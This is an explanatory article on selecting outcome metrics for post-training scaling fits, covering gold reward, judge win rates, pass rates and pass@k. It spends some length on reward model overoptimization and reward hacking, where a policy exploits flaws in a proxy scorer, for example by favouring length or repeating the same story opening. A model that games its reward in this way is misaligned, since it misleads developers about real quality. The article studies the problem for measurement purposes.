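# Choosing the Outcome Metric for Post-Training Scaling Fits

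## What a post-training scaling fit measures

A language model goes through two broad stages of training. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Post-training covers all later training, in which developers use smaller, more selective datasets or feedback on the model's own answers to teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. A post-training scaling fit is a curve that relates the quality of the resulting model to the amount of post-training it received. Developers use these curves to estimate what a large run will achieve before they pay for it, and to choose between training methods based on small runs.

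The vertical axis of the curve shows the outcome metric, the measure used for the model's quality. The horizontal axis shows the scaling variable, which may be compute, training steps, data, model size or the distance the model has moved from its starting point. The choice of outcome metric can determine the result. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes one set of runs comparing training methods. COMBO led on validation accuracy at step 40, while GSPO reached the highest training reward within 100 steps.

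### How post-training works

Most post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token, much as in pre-training. Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model generates its own answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and the model it started from is called the reference policy.

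An automatic check can grade some tasks. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) reproduced the full training sequence on a small scale with chess. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then ran reinforcement learning on puzzles. The policy earned a reward of 1 if every move matched the known solution and 0 otherwise. Mathematics problems with known answers and programs with unit tests can be graded the same way.

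A summary or a piece of advice has no answer key, so developers use human preferences instead. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which answer a person would prefer, and gives each answer a single score. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that score higher. Since the reward model only approximates what people want, researchers call it a proxy reward model.

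Direct preference optimization uses the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but without a separate reward model. It trains the policy to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using the reference policy's probabilities as the baseline. A researcher fitting a curve to these runs has no separate reward score to plot and must use an outcome metric from outside the training method.

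KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. For answers y that the policy gives to a prompt x, it is the average of

log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

where π is the policy's probability and π_ref the reference policy's. The value is zero when the two models agree exactly. An answer that the policy gives ten times as often as the reference policy contributes about 2.3 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used KL divergence as their scaling variable, both for reinforcement learning and for best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Best-of-n has an exact formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers amounts to a move of about 6 nats. Reinforcement learning used up far more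 KL divergence than best-of-n in their experiments, and they warn against using it to compare the two methods.

### Points, a curve and a prediction

Each point in a scaling fit gives the value of the scaling variable and the measured outcome for one trained model, or for one checkpoint saved partway through a run. The researcher picks a family of curves with a few adjustable parameters, finds the parameter values that bring the curve closest to the points, and extends the curve beyond them to predict further outcomes. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) fitted the early steps of a run to forecast the rest of it, and fitted models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to forecast how efficiently a 72-billion-parameter model would learn.

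Such a forecast needs a stable trend. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) call a scaling law predictable if measurements at small budgets approximate that trend well enough to extend it to larger budgets. They kept a checkpoint only if its validation reward entered a higher band than any earlier checkpoint had reached, so their curve describes the best result so far rather than the typical checkpoint. They measured compute as the total number of sampled answers (problems per step × answers per problem × steps). Shen and colleagues counted floating-point operations, and other groups count GPU-hours, which also depend on how well the software uses the hardware.

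A close fit is weak evidence when there are few data points. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fits six coefficients to 16 configurations, with an Elo rating (a single number calculated from wins and losses, as in chess) as the outcome. The paper cautions that its good fit does not establish a general law, partly because the grid is sparse and partly because the same learned evaluator had selected the checkpoints.

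### Why pre-training has a standard outcome and post-training does not

Pre-training researchers largely agree on using cross-entropy loss on held-out text as the vertical axis. This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* describes early studies that found smooth power laws in this loss across eight orders of magnitude of compute. The metric suits scaling fits because every model is evaluated on the same text and every token yields a graded measurement. If a model raises the probability of the right token from 0.1 to 0.2, the loss on that token falls by 0.69 nats, even if the model's top guess is still wrong.

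In post-training, developers want the answer that people prefer or that passes a check, rather than the likeliest continuation of ordinary text. A policy can improve at this while its loss on ordinary text gets worse, so developers use other measures, which depend on the task. Wolfe points out that studies of reinforcement learning usually fit reward or accuracy, which can vary a good deal with the domain, the benchmark and its mix of problems. Preference data and mathematics problems have no common scale, so results on one can't substitute for results on the other.

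The term "test loss" can hide what a fit measures. Tan and colleagues borrow it from the pre-training literature, but the metric they plot is one minus the pass rate on 500 held-out mathematics problems, so an answer with one wrong digit raises the loss as much as nonsense does.

### Four outcome metrics

Gold reward is the score from a separate, fixed reward model that stands in for human judgment in an experiment. This gold model labels the comparisons used to train the proxy reward model, and later scores the answers that training or selection produced. Researchers can then watch for overoptimization, where the proxy's score keeps rising while the gold score falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The evaluation uses 128 prompts with 8,192 answers each. The proxy picks the best of N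 answers, and the outcome is the gain in gold reward over an unselected answer, in units of a fixed standard deviation of gold scores.

Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a language-model judge prefers the policy's answer to a fixed opponent's. A win rate of 50% corresponds to equal quality. If the judge prefers the policy's answer on 310 of 500 prompts, the win rate is 62%, with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points from the choice of prompts alone.

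In most post-training fits, benchmark accuracy is a pass rate, meaning the average share of single attempts that pass an automatic check. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) held out 1,000 mathematics prompts from their training data and sampled 16 answers to each every 100 training steps, so each of their points averages 16,000 graded answers. On multiple-choice tests, "accuracy" can be measured differently. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes comparing probabilities, where the model scores if it gives the correct option a higher probability than the wrong ones and doesn't need to write an answer.

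Pass@k is the average chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes. For independent attempts at a problem with single-attempt probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 40% chance of solving it within ten attempts and a 99% chance within a hundred. Pass@1 is the same as the pass rate. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.6% at pass@1, 65.3% at pass@10 and 78.1% at pass@100 on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American school mathematics competition.

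| | Gold reward | Win rate | Benchmark accuracy | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | No fixed limits | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |
| Unit | Usually standard deviations of gold scores | Share of comparisons | Share of attempts | Expected share of problems |
| Meaning of zero | By convention, the average score of the starting policy | The judge never prefers the policy | No attempt passes | No problem falls within k attempts |
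| Main sources of error | Gaps between the gold model and human judgment; sampling of answers | The judge's biases, such as a taste for long answers; number of prompts | Faulty checks; small benchmarks | Rare successes on hard problems; too few attempts |
| Cost | One run of a large reward model per answer | One judge call per comparison, two if the order is swapped | Cheap checks; the cost lies in sampling | At least k attempts per problem |
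| What can change while the model stays the same | Choice of gold model; centring and scaling | Judge version or prompt; opponent | Prompt format; answer extraction; length limit | The same settings as for accuracy, sampling temperature above all, and k |

Gold reward is the only one of the four without an upper limit, and its zero point is a convention. Gao and colleagues note that adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores doesn't change which answer it ranks higher, so they shifted each model's scores to make the starting policy average zero. A gold reward of 1.2 has no meaning outside the experiment that produced it, whereas a pass rate of 60% does, but only to someone who knows which problems it refers to.

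### Three families of curve

In the formulas below, C is the scaling variable, usually compute, and R(C) is the outcome. The fit determines the other parameters, except for C_ref and the R₀ in the log-sigmoid law. C_ref is a reference amount of compute that the researcher chooses, and this R₀ is the outcome at the start.

A power law has the form

R(C) = A − D / C^B

At large compute, the outcome approaches the asymptote A, and each doubling of compute shrinks the remaining gap by the same factor. With B = 0.5, quadrupling compute halves the gap. Tan and colleagues fit a power law with no floor to the error rate, which implies that the model approaches a perfect score as compute grows.

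A log-linear law has the form

R(C) = R_ref + B · log₁₀(C / C_ref)

Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same B points, so the line rises without limit. A pass rate that starts at 40% and gains 10 points per tenfold increase would reach 100% after six increases and then exceed it. Shen and colleagues used this form deliberately as a local approximation, for runs too short to show where they would level off.

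A log-sigmoid law has the form

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

The log-sigmoid curve starts near R₀, is halfway to the asymptote A at C = C_mid, and flattens towards A at large compute. Khatri and colleagues chose it over the power law because power laws fitted to the early part of a run overestimated the level at which the run later settled. They also show that when C is much larger than C_mid, the log-sigmoid law reduces to the power law A − D / C^B, where D = (A − R₀) · C_mid^B.

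The data points may not show which family of curves is right. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that log-sigmoid and log-linear fits were often nearly indistinguishable over the range of compute fitted. The two can still predict very different results at higher compute. In a made-up example, a log-sigmoid curve rises from 30% to an asymptote of 70% with B = 1, and a straight line (on a logarithmic compute axis) is tangent to it at the midpoint. At twice the midpoint compute, the curve gives 56.7% and the line 56.9%, a gap too small for any ordinary benchmark to detect. At ten times the midpoint compute they give 66% and 73%, and at a hundred times, 70% and 96%.

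### What a fit needs from its metric

An outcome metric can support a scaling fit if it measures the same thing at every point, can change over the range studied, and is related to what the reader wants to predict.

A scaling fit compares measurements with one another, so the metric must mean the same thing at every point on the curve. A lenient answer checker that adds two percentage points to every measurement raises the curve without changing its shape, but if that checker is introduced halfway through the study, the increase looks like progress. Keeping the prompts, scorer and sampling settings fixed helps prevent this, as does selecting checkpoints by a rule that does not depend on the metric.

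A metric has room to move when its scores are far from the floor and the ceiling, relative to the noise. Shen and colleagues sorted their chess puzzles into five levels of difficulty and left the hardest out of their overall scores because their models rarely solved it. They used only the third and fourth levels for the scaling fits. On easier puzzles the stronger models had close to perfect scores, which flattened their measured slopes and made models that learned well appear to improve slowly. A transformation such as the logit can stretch the scale near its ends, but it cannot recover information missing from a saturated benchmark's scores. Noise also makes changes harder to detect. The 32.6% at pass@1 in *Don't Let Gains FADE* has a margin of 4.2 points, and one of the reinforcement learning methods in the same comparison reached 35.7% with a margin of 4.6, so a curve through two such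 points could slope either way.

The link to the prediction is the hardest property to check, because a metric can give a smooth and accurate fit without measuring the outcome someone wants to predict. In the chess experiments, pass@1 kept rising with reinforcement learning, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models. A pass@1 fit therefore suits someone who wants to know how often a single answer will be right, but it would mislead someone who plans to sample 16 answers and verify them. Khatri and colleagues got the predictable curve they wanted by using held-out problems from the training distribution, but in some of their small-batch runs, the score on those problems kept improving after progress on outside benchmarks had stalled.

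## Fitting to the score of a gold reward model

Developers who train on human preferences want to know whether people will prefer the new model's answers. Asking people at every point on a scaling curve is expensive, because neighbouring points differ so slightly that each takes many comparisons to measure. In 2022 Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model instead, and many later studies copy their design.

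### The original experiment

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers, each pair written by a policy to the same prompt, and labeled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They held back 10% of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score of the answers as the policy moved away from its starting point.

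These labels contained no noise, since even a tiny difference in gold score always produced the same label. Human raters are less consistent, and Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) put typical agreement between annotators at 60–75% in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They repeated the experiment with openly available models and flipped 25% of the labels in some runs. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with at most 1.3 billion, to imitate human preferences that are too complex for the proxy to capture.

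The researcher therefore chooses how far apart the proxy and the gold model are. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares three proxies with one gold model on 5,000 pairs. A small off-the-shelf proxy agreed with the gold model on 73.6% of pairs, a small proxy fine-tuned on gold labels on 85.7%, and a larger off-the-shelf proxy on 95.2%. An experiment with the larger proxy leaves less room for overoptimization. These figures don't measure how far a commercial reward model is from human judgment.

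### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues used the square root of KL divergence, written d, as the scaling variable, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. For best-of-n they found

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy. The fit determines α and β separately for each method and proxy. A larger α makes the gold score rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it turn downwards sooner.

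The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope is zero:

α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/2β

Putting this value back into the formula gives a peak height of α²/4β. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats of KL divergence, with a gain of 1.25. Best-of-n reaches that point at about 1,400 answers per prompt. (One chart caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

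For reinforcement learning, the slope is zero where

α − β log d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1)

and the peak height is β · exp(α/β − 1). With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at d ≈ 7.4, or about 55 nats, with a gain of 1.48. The exponential makes this estimate fragile. If β is really 0.18, the peak moves to 106 nats. The same 10% error in the best-of-n example only moves the peak from 6.25 to 7.7 nats. A reinforcement learning run that stops well before its peak is therefore a poor guide to where the peak lies.

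The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small amounts of training. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which fixes the slope, but the new formula extrapolated much worse. They also tried replacing the logarithm with a power of d. This needed an extra parameter, and the best fits gave a small exponent, which makes the power behave almost like a logarithm.

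Part of the shortfall in gold reward has a simple explanation. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting answers with high proxy scores then partly selects for lucky noise, and the expected gold gain is the proxy gain multiplied by

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the noise has a third of the gold score's variance, 75% of any proxy gain is real. Under this model, the gold score would rise as long as the proxy score did. Since the gold score eventually fell, Gao and colleagues suspected that the proxy also gives inaccurate scores to answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, a proxy might learn to reward longer answers and keep doing so after extra length stops helping. Gao and colleagues linked the β term to these failures but didn't test the link directly.

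The KL divergence on the horizontal axis can also be wrong. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual formula for best-of-n as an upper bound that is tight only under certain assumptions. If a policy gives just two answers to a prompt, each half the time, no method of choosing between them can produce a divergence above log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Prompts with short factual answers can come close to this case, while long answers rarely repeat. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami and colleagues, 2024) proposes an estimator that also accounts for the answers' probabilities under the reference policy.

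### What a unit of gold reward means

Gao and colleagues centred the scores on the initial policy, then rescaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. A gain of 1 is therefore one standard deviation of gold scores, and how much improvement that represents depends on the gold model and on the answers used to calculate the standard deviation.

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons so that the difference between two answers' raw scores gives the log-odds that a rater prefers the first. If a gold model's raw scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, an answer that scores one standard deviation higher than another should win 62% of comparisons, compared with 88% if the standard deviation is 2. Rescaling the scores to unit standard deviation makes both differences appear as a gain of 1.

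Multiplying every gold score by a positive number multiplies α and β by the same number, so α/2β and exp(α/β − 1) stay the same. The KL divergence at which the mean gold score peaks therefore doesn't change, and neither does the order in which the metric ranks two runs. The height of the peak does change, so a researcher can't compare gains across gold models, which may score in different units. A new gold model may also rank the answers differently, and then the peak can move to a different KL divergence.

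A nonlinear transformation of the scores can move the peak even if the gold model stays the same. Suppose one checkpoint scores 1 on every prompt, while another scores 0 on half the prompts and 3 on the other half. The second has the higher mean, 1.5 against 1. If the researcher caps all scores at 1, the second checkpoint's mean drops to 0.5 and the first has the higher mean. Converting scores to win rates is nonlinear in a similar way, although later researchers have used Gao and colleagues' formula for win rates too. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports its gold results as the share of comparisons in which the gold model scores the policy's answer above a reference answer, so its figures do not belong on the same axis as mean gold scores.

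The proxy's scores also need a scale. Gao and colleagues adjusted each proxy so that its score differences matched the gold model's confidence as closely as possible. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* divides each proxy's scores by their standard deviation. This choice affects the apparent gap between the proxy and gold curves but not the location of the gold peak.

### How well the laws predict

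Gao and colleagues chose their formulas by trying alternatives on the curves in their paper, so the good fit to those curves is weak evidence for the formulas. The best-of-n formula had a better test, because they settled on it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that it predicted the new gold scores well. The range of this extrapolation was modest, though, since sampling sixty times as many answers raises the KL divergence only from 5.9 to 10 nats, and d from 2.4 to 3.2.

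Going further soon takes a lot of compute, because each extra nat requires about 2.7 times as many answers. Coste and colleagues stopped at n = 12,500, and estimated that generating and scoring that many answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100 GPU.

Reinforcement learning reaches higher KL divergence with less compute, but separate runs can differ, and a curve from a single run doesn't show by how much. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses eight random seeds in most settings and plots the mean and standard deviation of gold reward within bands of KL divergence.

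For best-of-n, the fitted coefficients α and β changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep α constant and let only β vary. These trends make it possible to estimate the peak for a proxy size that nobody has trained. Gao and colleagues left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which did not fit the pattern and were barely better than chance at predicting the gold model's preferences.

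They had less success fitting the proxy score. A straight line in d fitted poorly because the measured curve bent slightly, and the formulas that worked for the gold score underestimated the proxy score at high KL divergence. This limits the laws' practical use, because a developer without a gold model sees only the proxy score and cannot reliably infer from its curve, using these fits, when real quality will start to fall.

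Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, and the larger policy's gold score rose less between its starting point and its peak. The two policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *Does RLHF Scale?* that larger policies benefit less from training against a fixed reward model.

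A larger policy can gain less and still end up better, because it starts from a higher score. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov fitted the gold ratings that their policies reached at their best checkpoints. Each doubling of policy size was associated with 176 more Elo points under one type of proxy and 119 under another. These ratings include the larger model's higher starting score, so the fit shows how the peak rating, rather than the gain, changes with policy size. Fitting the gain also assumes that the same increase in gold reward represents an equal improvement for strong and weak models.

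### Adding the amount of preference data

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data led to higher gold scores, but the coefficients followed a less regular trend than they did with proxy size. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed a law for the amount of data in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

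√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use.

The K part builds on a proof in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) that the gain can't grow faster than the square root of the KL divergence if extreme scores are no more common than in a normal distribution. Heavier tails raise the limit. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, the limit is σ√(2K). Picking the best of 1,000 answers with a perfect scorer would gain 3.24 standard deviations on average, close to the limit of 3.44 at K = 5.9 nats.

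The data set a second ceiling. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If only a fraction p of them are relevant to a given prompt, the proxy has learned about roughly 2pM useful answers, and no policy can expect to do better than picking the best of those. Combining the two ceilings gives

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Aouad and colleagues also constructed datasets and policies that achieve the same rate of growth, up to a constant factor. Once K reaches about log(pM), further optimization can't increase the best achievable gain. The law levels off because it describes that best gain, whereas Gao and colleagues' formulas also describe how a policy's score falls after its peak.

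A developer could use this law to decide how far to train, by increasing the KL budget with the logarithm of the dataset size. The law doesn't determine the budget itself, because p is unknown. With 300,000 comparisons, log(pM) is 12.6 nats if p = 1 and 8 nats if p = 0.01.

The 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 prompts. Aouad and colleagues trained ten proxies in each setting, on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest mean gold gain that best-of-N reached. They then fitted a + b·f(M) to the ten results, trying four candidates for f. They repeated this with tilting, an idealized form of reinforcement learning that gives more weight to sampled answers with high proxy scores instead of training a new policy.

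The table shows R² (the share of the variation that the fit accounts for) in four of the ten settings.

| Proxy size | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noiseless | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Noiseless | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

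The results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but provide much weaker evidence on whether √log M is better than log M. Over this range of data, curves of the two forms with the same endpoints never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. The paper's statistical tests found no significant difference between the two forms for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, but favoured √log M for both larger proxies with noiseless labels. A developer extrapolating to far more data should calculate both forms and treat the difference between them as part of the uncertainty.

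Aouad and colleagues produced noisy labels by drawing each preference at random, with a probability that depended on the difference in gold score. This changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. R² fell to between 0.947 and 0.963, and log M fitted slightly better than √log M for the smallest proxy. The 97% to 99% range in the paper's abstract therefore applies only to noiseless labels. Aouad and colleagues suggest that the predicted shape may need more data to emerge when labels are noisy, but they haven't tested this. The noisy results are more relevant to developers because human labels are also noisy.

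The experiments enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The curve may therefore reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons. A developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts could see a different trend.

The theory's assumption that rewards are normally distributed is also only approximately true. Aouad and colleagues examined the gold scores on four prompts, and all four distributions had a longer tail on the low side. The law still fit, which suggests that it can hold when its assumptions are only roughly met.

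### When the gold model is wrong

All these fits treat the gold model as correct, but it is a learned scorer that makes errors. One of the prompts in Gao and colleagues' paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, its top answer was a sentence about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, its top answer was about potholes, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Averaging over many prompts reduces this kind of error if it is random, but the error remains in the curve if optimization systematically favours answers that the gold model overrates.

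This is most likely at high KL divergence, where the policy writes answers unlike any in the gold model's training data. The proxy has the same weakness, and if both models overrate the same unusual answers, the gold score will keep rising while human opinion falls. The experiment would then put the peak too late or miss it. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their design leaves out the gap between labels and what people want. They also warned that their results might not transfer to real settings because reward models can be strongly correlated.

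In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model in one experiment. In another, they checked its scores against human and language-model judges and found that it gave high scores to some poor and unusual answers.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reports the most detailed check with a second judge, on creative writing. Raychev and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on pairs of stories from Reddit, where votes showed which story readers preferred. The model agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. People wrote all of these stories, so the figure doesn't measure the model's accuracy on stories from an optimized policy. In one setting, the gold model gave its highest rating to a checkpoint that began 94% of its stories with the same line. Readers who saw many of these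 stories might object to the repetition, but the gold model can't detect it because it compares only two stories at a time.

The study compared proxies that reason before giving a verdict with proxies that answer immediately. Policies trained with the immediate-answer proxies reached higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight settings. The gold model belongs to the same model family as the proxies and also answers immediately, so it may share some of their biases. Raychev and colleagues raised this possibility and checked two of the settings with a different, much larger judge, which chose the stories from policies trained with immediate-answer proxies in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, 95% interval 41.7% to 63.1%).

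The researchers called the result inconclusive, but the second judge's win rates were lower than the gold ratings would suggest. If the ratings follow the usual 400-point Elo scale, the gaps in these two settings correspond to win rates of about 69% and 82%, compared with 42.5% and 62.5% from the second judge. Some drop was likely because the researchers chose each run's checkpoint by its gold rating, and a score chosen for being high tends to include some luck. The second judge also came from the same model family and used different grading instructions, so the comparison can't show which of the two is closer to human taste.

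A researcher can look for this problem by measuring agreement on the policy's own answers during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does this for the proxy and the gold model every 50 steps. Running the same test between the gold model and human raters, on a few hundred answers from before and after the fitted peak, would show whether human ratings also fall when the gold score does. Four years after the original experiment, Aouad and colleagues still list tests with human preferences as future work.

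## Fitting to win rates given by a judge

Researchers can also fit a curve to win rates given by a judge, which requires no gold model. The result depends on the opponent and on how they collect and count the verdicts. Because a win rate must stay between 0% and 100%, a steady trend can also look curved.

### How a judge produces a win rate

The researcher fixes a set of prompts and an opponent, collects answers to every prompt from both the policy and the opponent, and has the judge model compare them. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used example, AlpacaEval, which has 805 prompts and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge. The judge gives a probability that the policy's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the policy and the opponent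 turns a win rate of 62% into 38%.

Judges often favour an answer because of its position. Suppose a judge picks whichever answer comes first on 20% of prompts, and the policy wins 70% of the others on merit. The policy scores 76% if its answer always comes first and 56% if it always comes second. Judging every pair in both orders gives 66%. Random order also gives 66% on average, but with more noise, because the order alone decides a fifth of the comparisons. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found that using both orders worked better than random order for stronger judges.

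A win rate also needs a rule for counting ties. If the policy wins 40 comparisons, ties 30 and loses 30, its win rate is 55% with each tie as half a win, 57% with ties excluded, and 40% if only outright wins count. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) counts a tie as half a win, following Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models. The choice of rule can change the direction of a trend. If further training turns 20 of the 30 ties into 10 wins and 10 losses, the win rate stays at 55% under the first rule, falls from 57% to 56% under the second, and rises from 40% to 50% under the third.

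Some studies plot a net preference rate, which is wins minus losses divided by the number of comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* does so in a side experiment. On that scale, a win rate of 55%, with ties counted as half a win, becomes 10%, and equal quality is zero.

### How win rate relates to reward

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, links win rates to reward. It assumes that each answer has a latent reward r, which nobody observes directly, and that the probability of the judge preferring answer A to answer B is

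P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives

win rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

where the gap is r_A − r_B. Each extra unit of gap multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.7.

The table applies this formula to five checkpoints from an imaginary run. Each checkpoint is one unit of latent reward better than the one before.

| Gain in latent reward since the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
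|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the starting model | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| Win rate against an opponent 2 units stronger | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Win rate against an opponent 4 units stronger | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% |

Against the starting model, the steps raise the win rate by 23, 15, 7 and 3 percentage points, which looks like diminishing returns although the model improves at a constant rate. Against an opponent 2 units stronger, the same checkpoints fall on the steep part of the curve, where the trend is nearly straight. Against the strongest opponent, progress seems to accelerate. A saturating curve fitted to the first row would have an asymptote near 100%, but the asymptote would come from the percentage scale, not from any limit on the model.

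High win rates also measure the gap less precisely. For n independent prompts and a win rate p, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly

1 / √(n · p(1 − p))

With 500 prompts, this is 0.09 at a win rate of 50% and 0.34 at 98%. The last checkpoint in the first row would need about 14 times as many prompts as the first for the same precision.

Solving the formula for the gap gives log(p/(1 − p)), the logit of the win rate. Xu and colleagues used it to estimate the difference in quality between two answers to a single prompt. It is less reliable for a win rate averaged over many prompts. If a policy leads its opponent by 4 units on half the prompts and equals it on the rest, its average lead is 2 units, which would correspond to a win rate of 88%. The actual win rate is 74%, which converts to a lead of only about 1 unit. Averaging over a mix of easy and hard comparisons therefore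 flattens the curve.

The formula's treatment of very high and very low win rates also rests on an assumption. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes an older alternative that uses a normal distribution where Bradley-Terry uses a logistic one. If both models have the same slope at 50%, a 73% win rate means a gap of about 1 under either, but a 98% win rate means a gap of about 4 under the logistic model and 3.3 under the normal one. Trends that rely on such extreme win rates therefore depend partly on which distribution is used.

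### Choosing the opponent

Many benchmarks use a very strong model as the opponent. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested this practice in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. They had judges compare every pair of 22 models on each of the 750 prompts in the Arena-Hard v2.0 benchmark, and checked how well comparisons with a single opponent reproduced the ranking from all pairs. Opponents from the middle of the ranking did best. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order) was 0.957 when the opponent was Gemma 3 27B and 0.818 when it was o3, the strongest model in the set.

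OpenAI's o3 beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts can't be used to rank the others. A prompt is informative about two models only if the judge gives them different verdicts against the shared opponent. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the opponent and 61% with o3 Mini. If the better of two models gets the better verdict on 55% of the informative prompts, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs 617 of them to detect its lead with 80% power. That means about 1,000 prompts in total with o3 Mini and 1,400 with o3, both more than the benchmark's 750.

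Neighbouring checkpoints of one run often differ by less than that, so this problem is worse for scaling fits. An opponent near the middle of the range of checkpoints wastes the fewest prompts. The opponent should stay the same throughout the study, but the later checkpoints of a long run can become too strong for it. A researcher can then add a stronger opponent and measure several checkpoints against both. Under the Bradley-Terry model, changing the opponent shifts every checkpoint's gap by the same amount. If the shift varies by more than noise can explain, a single scale can't describe the comparisons.

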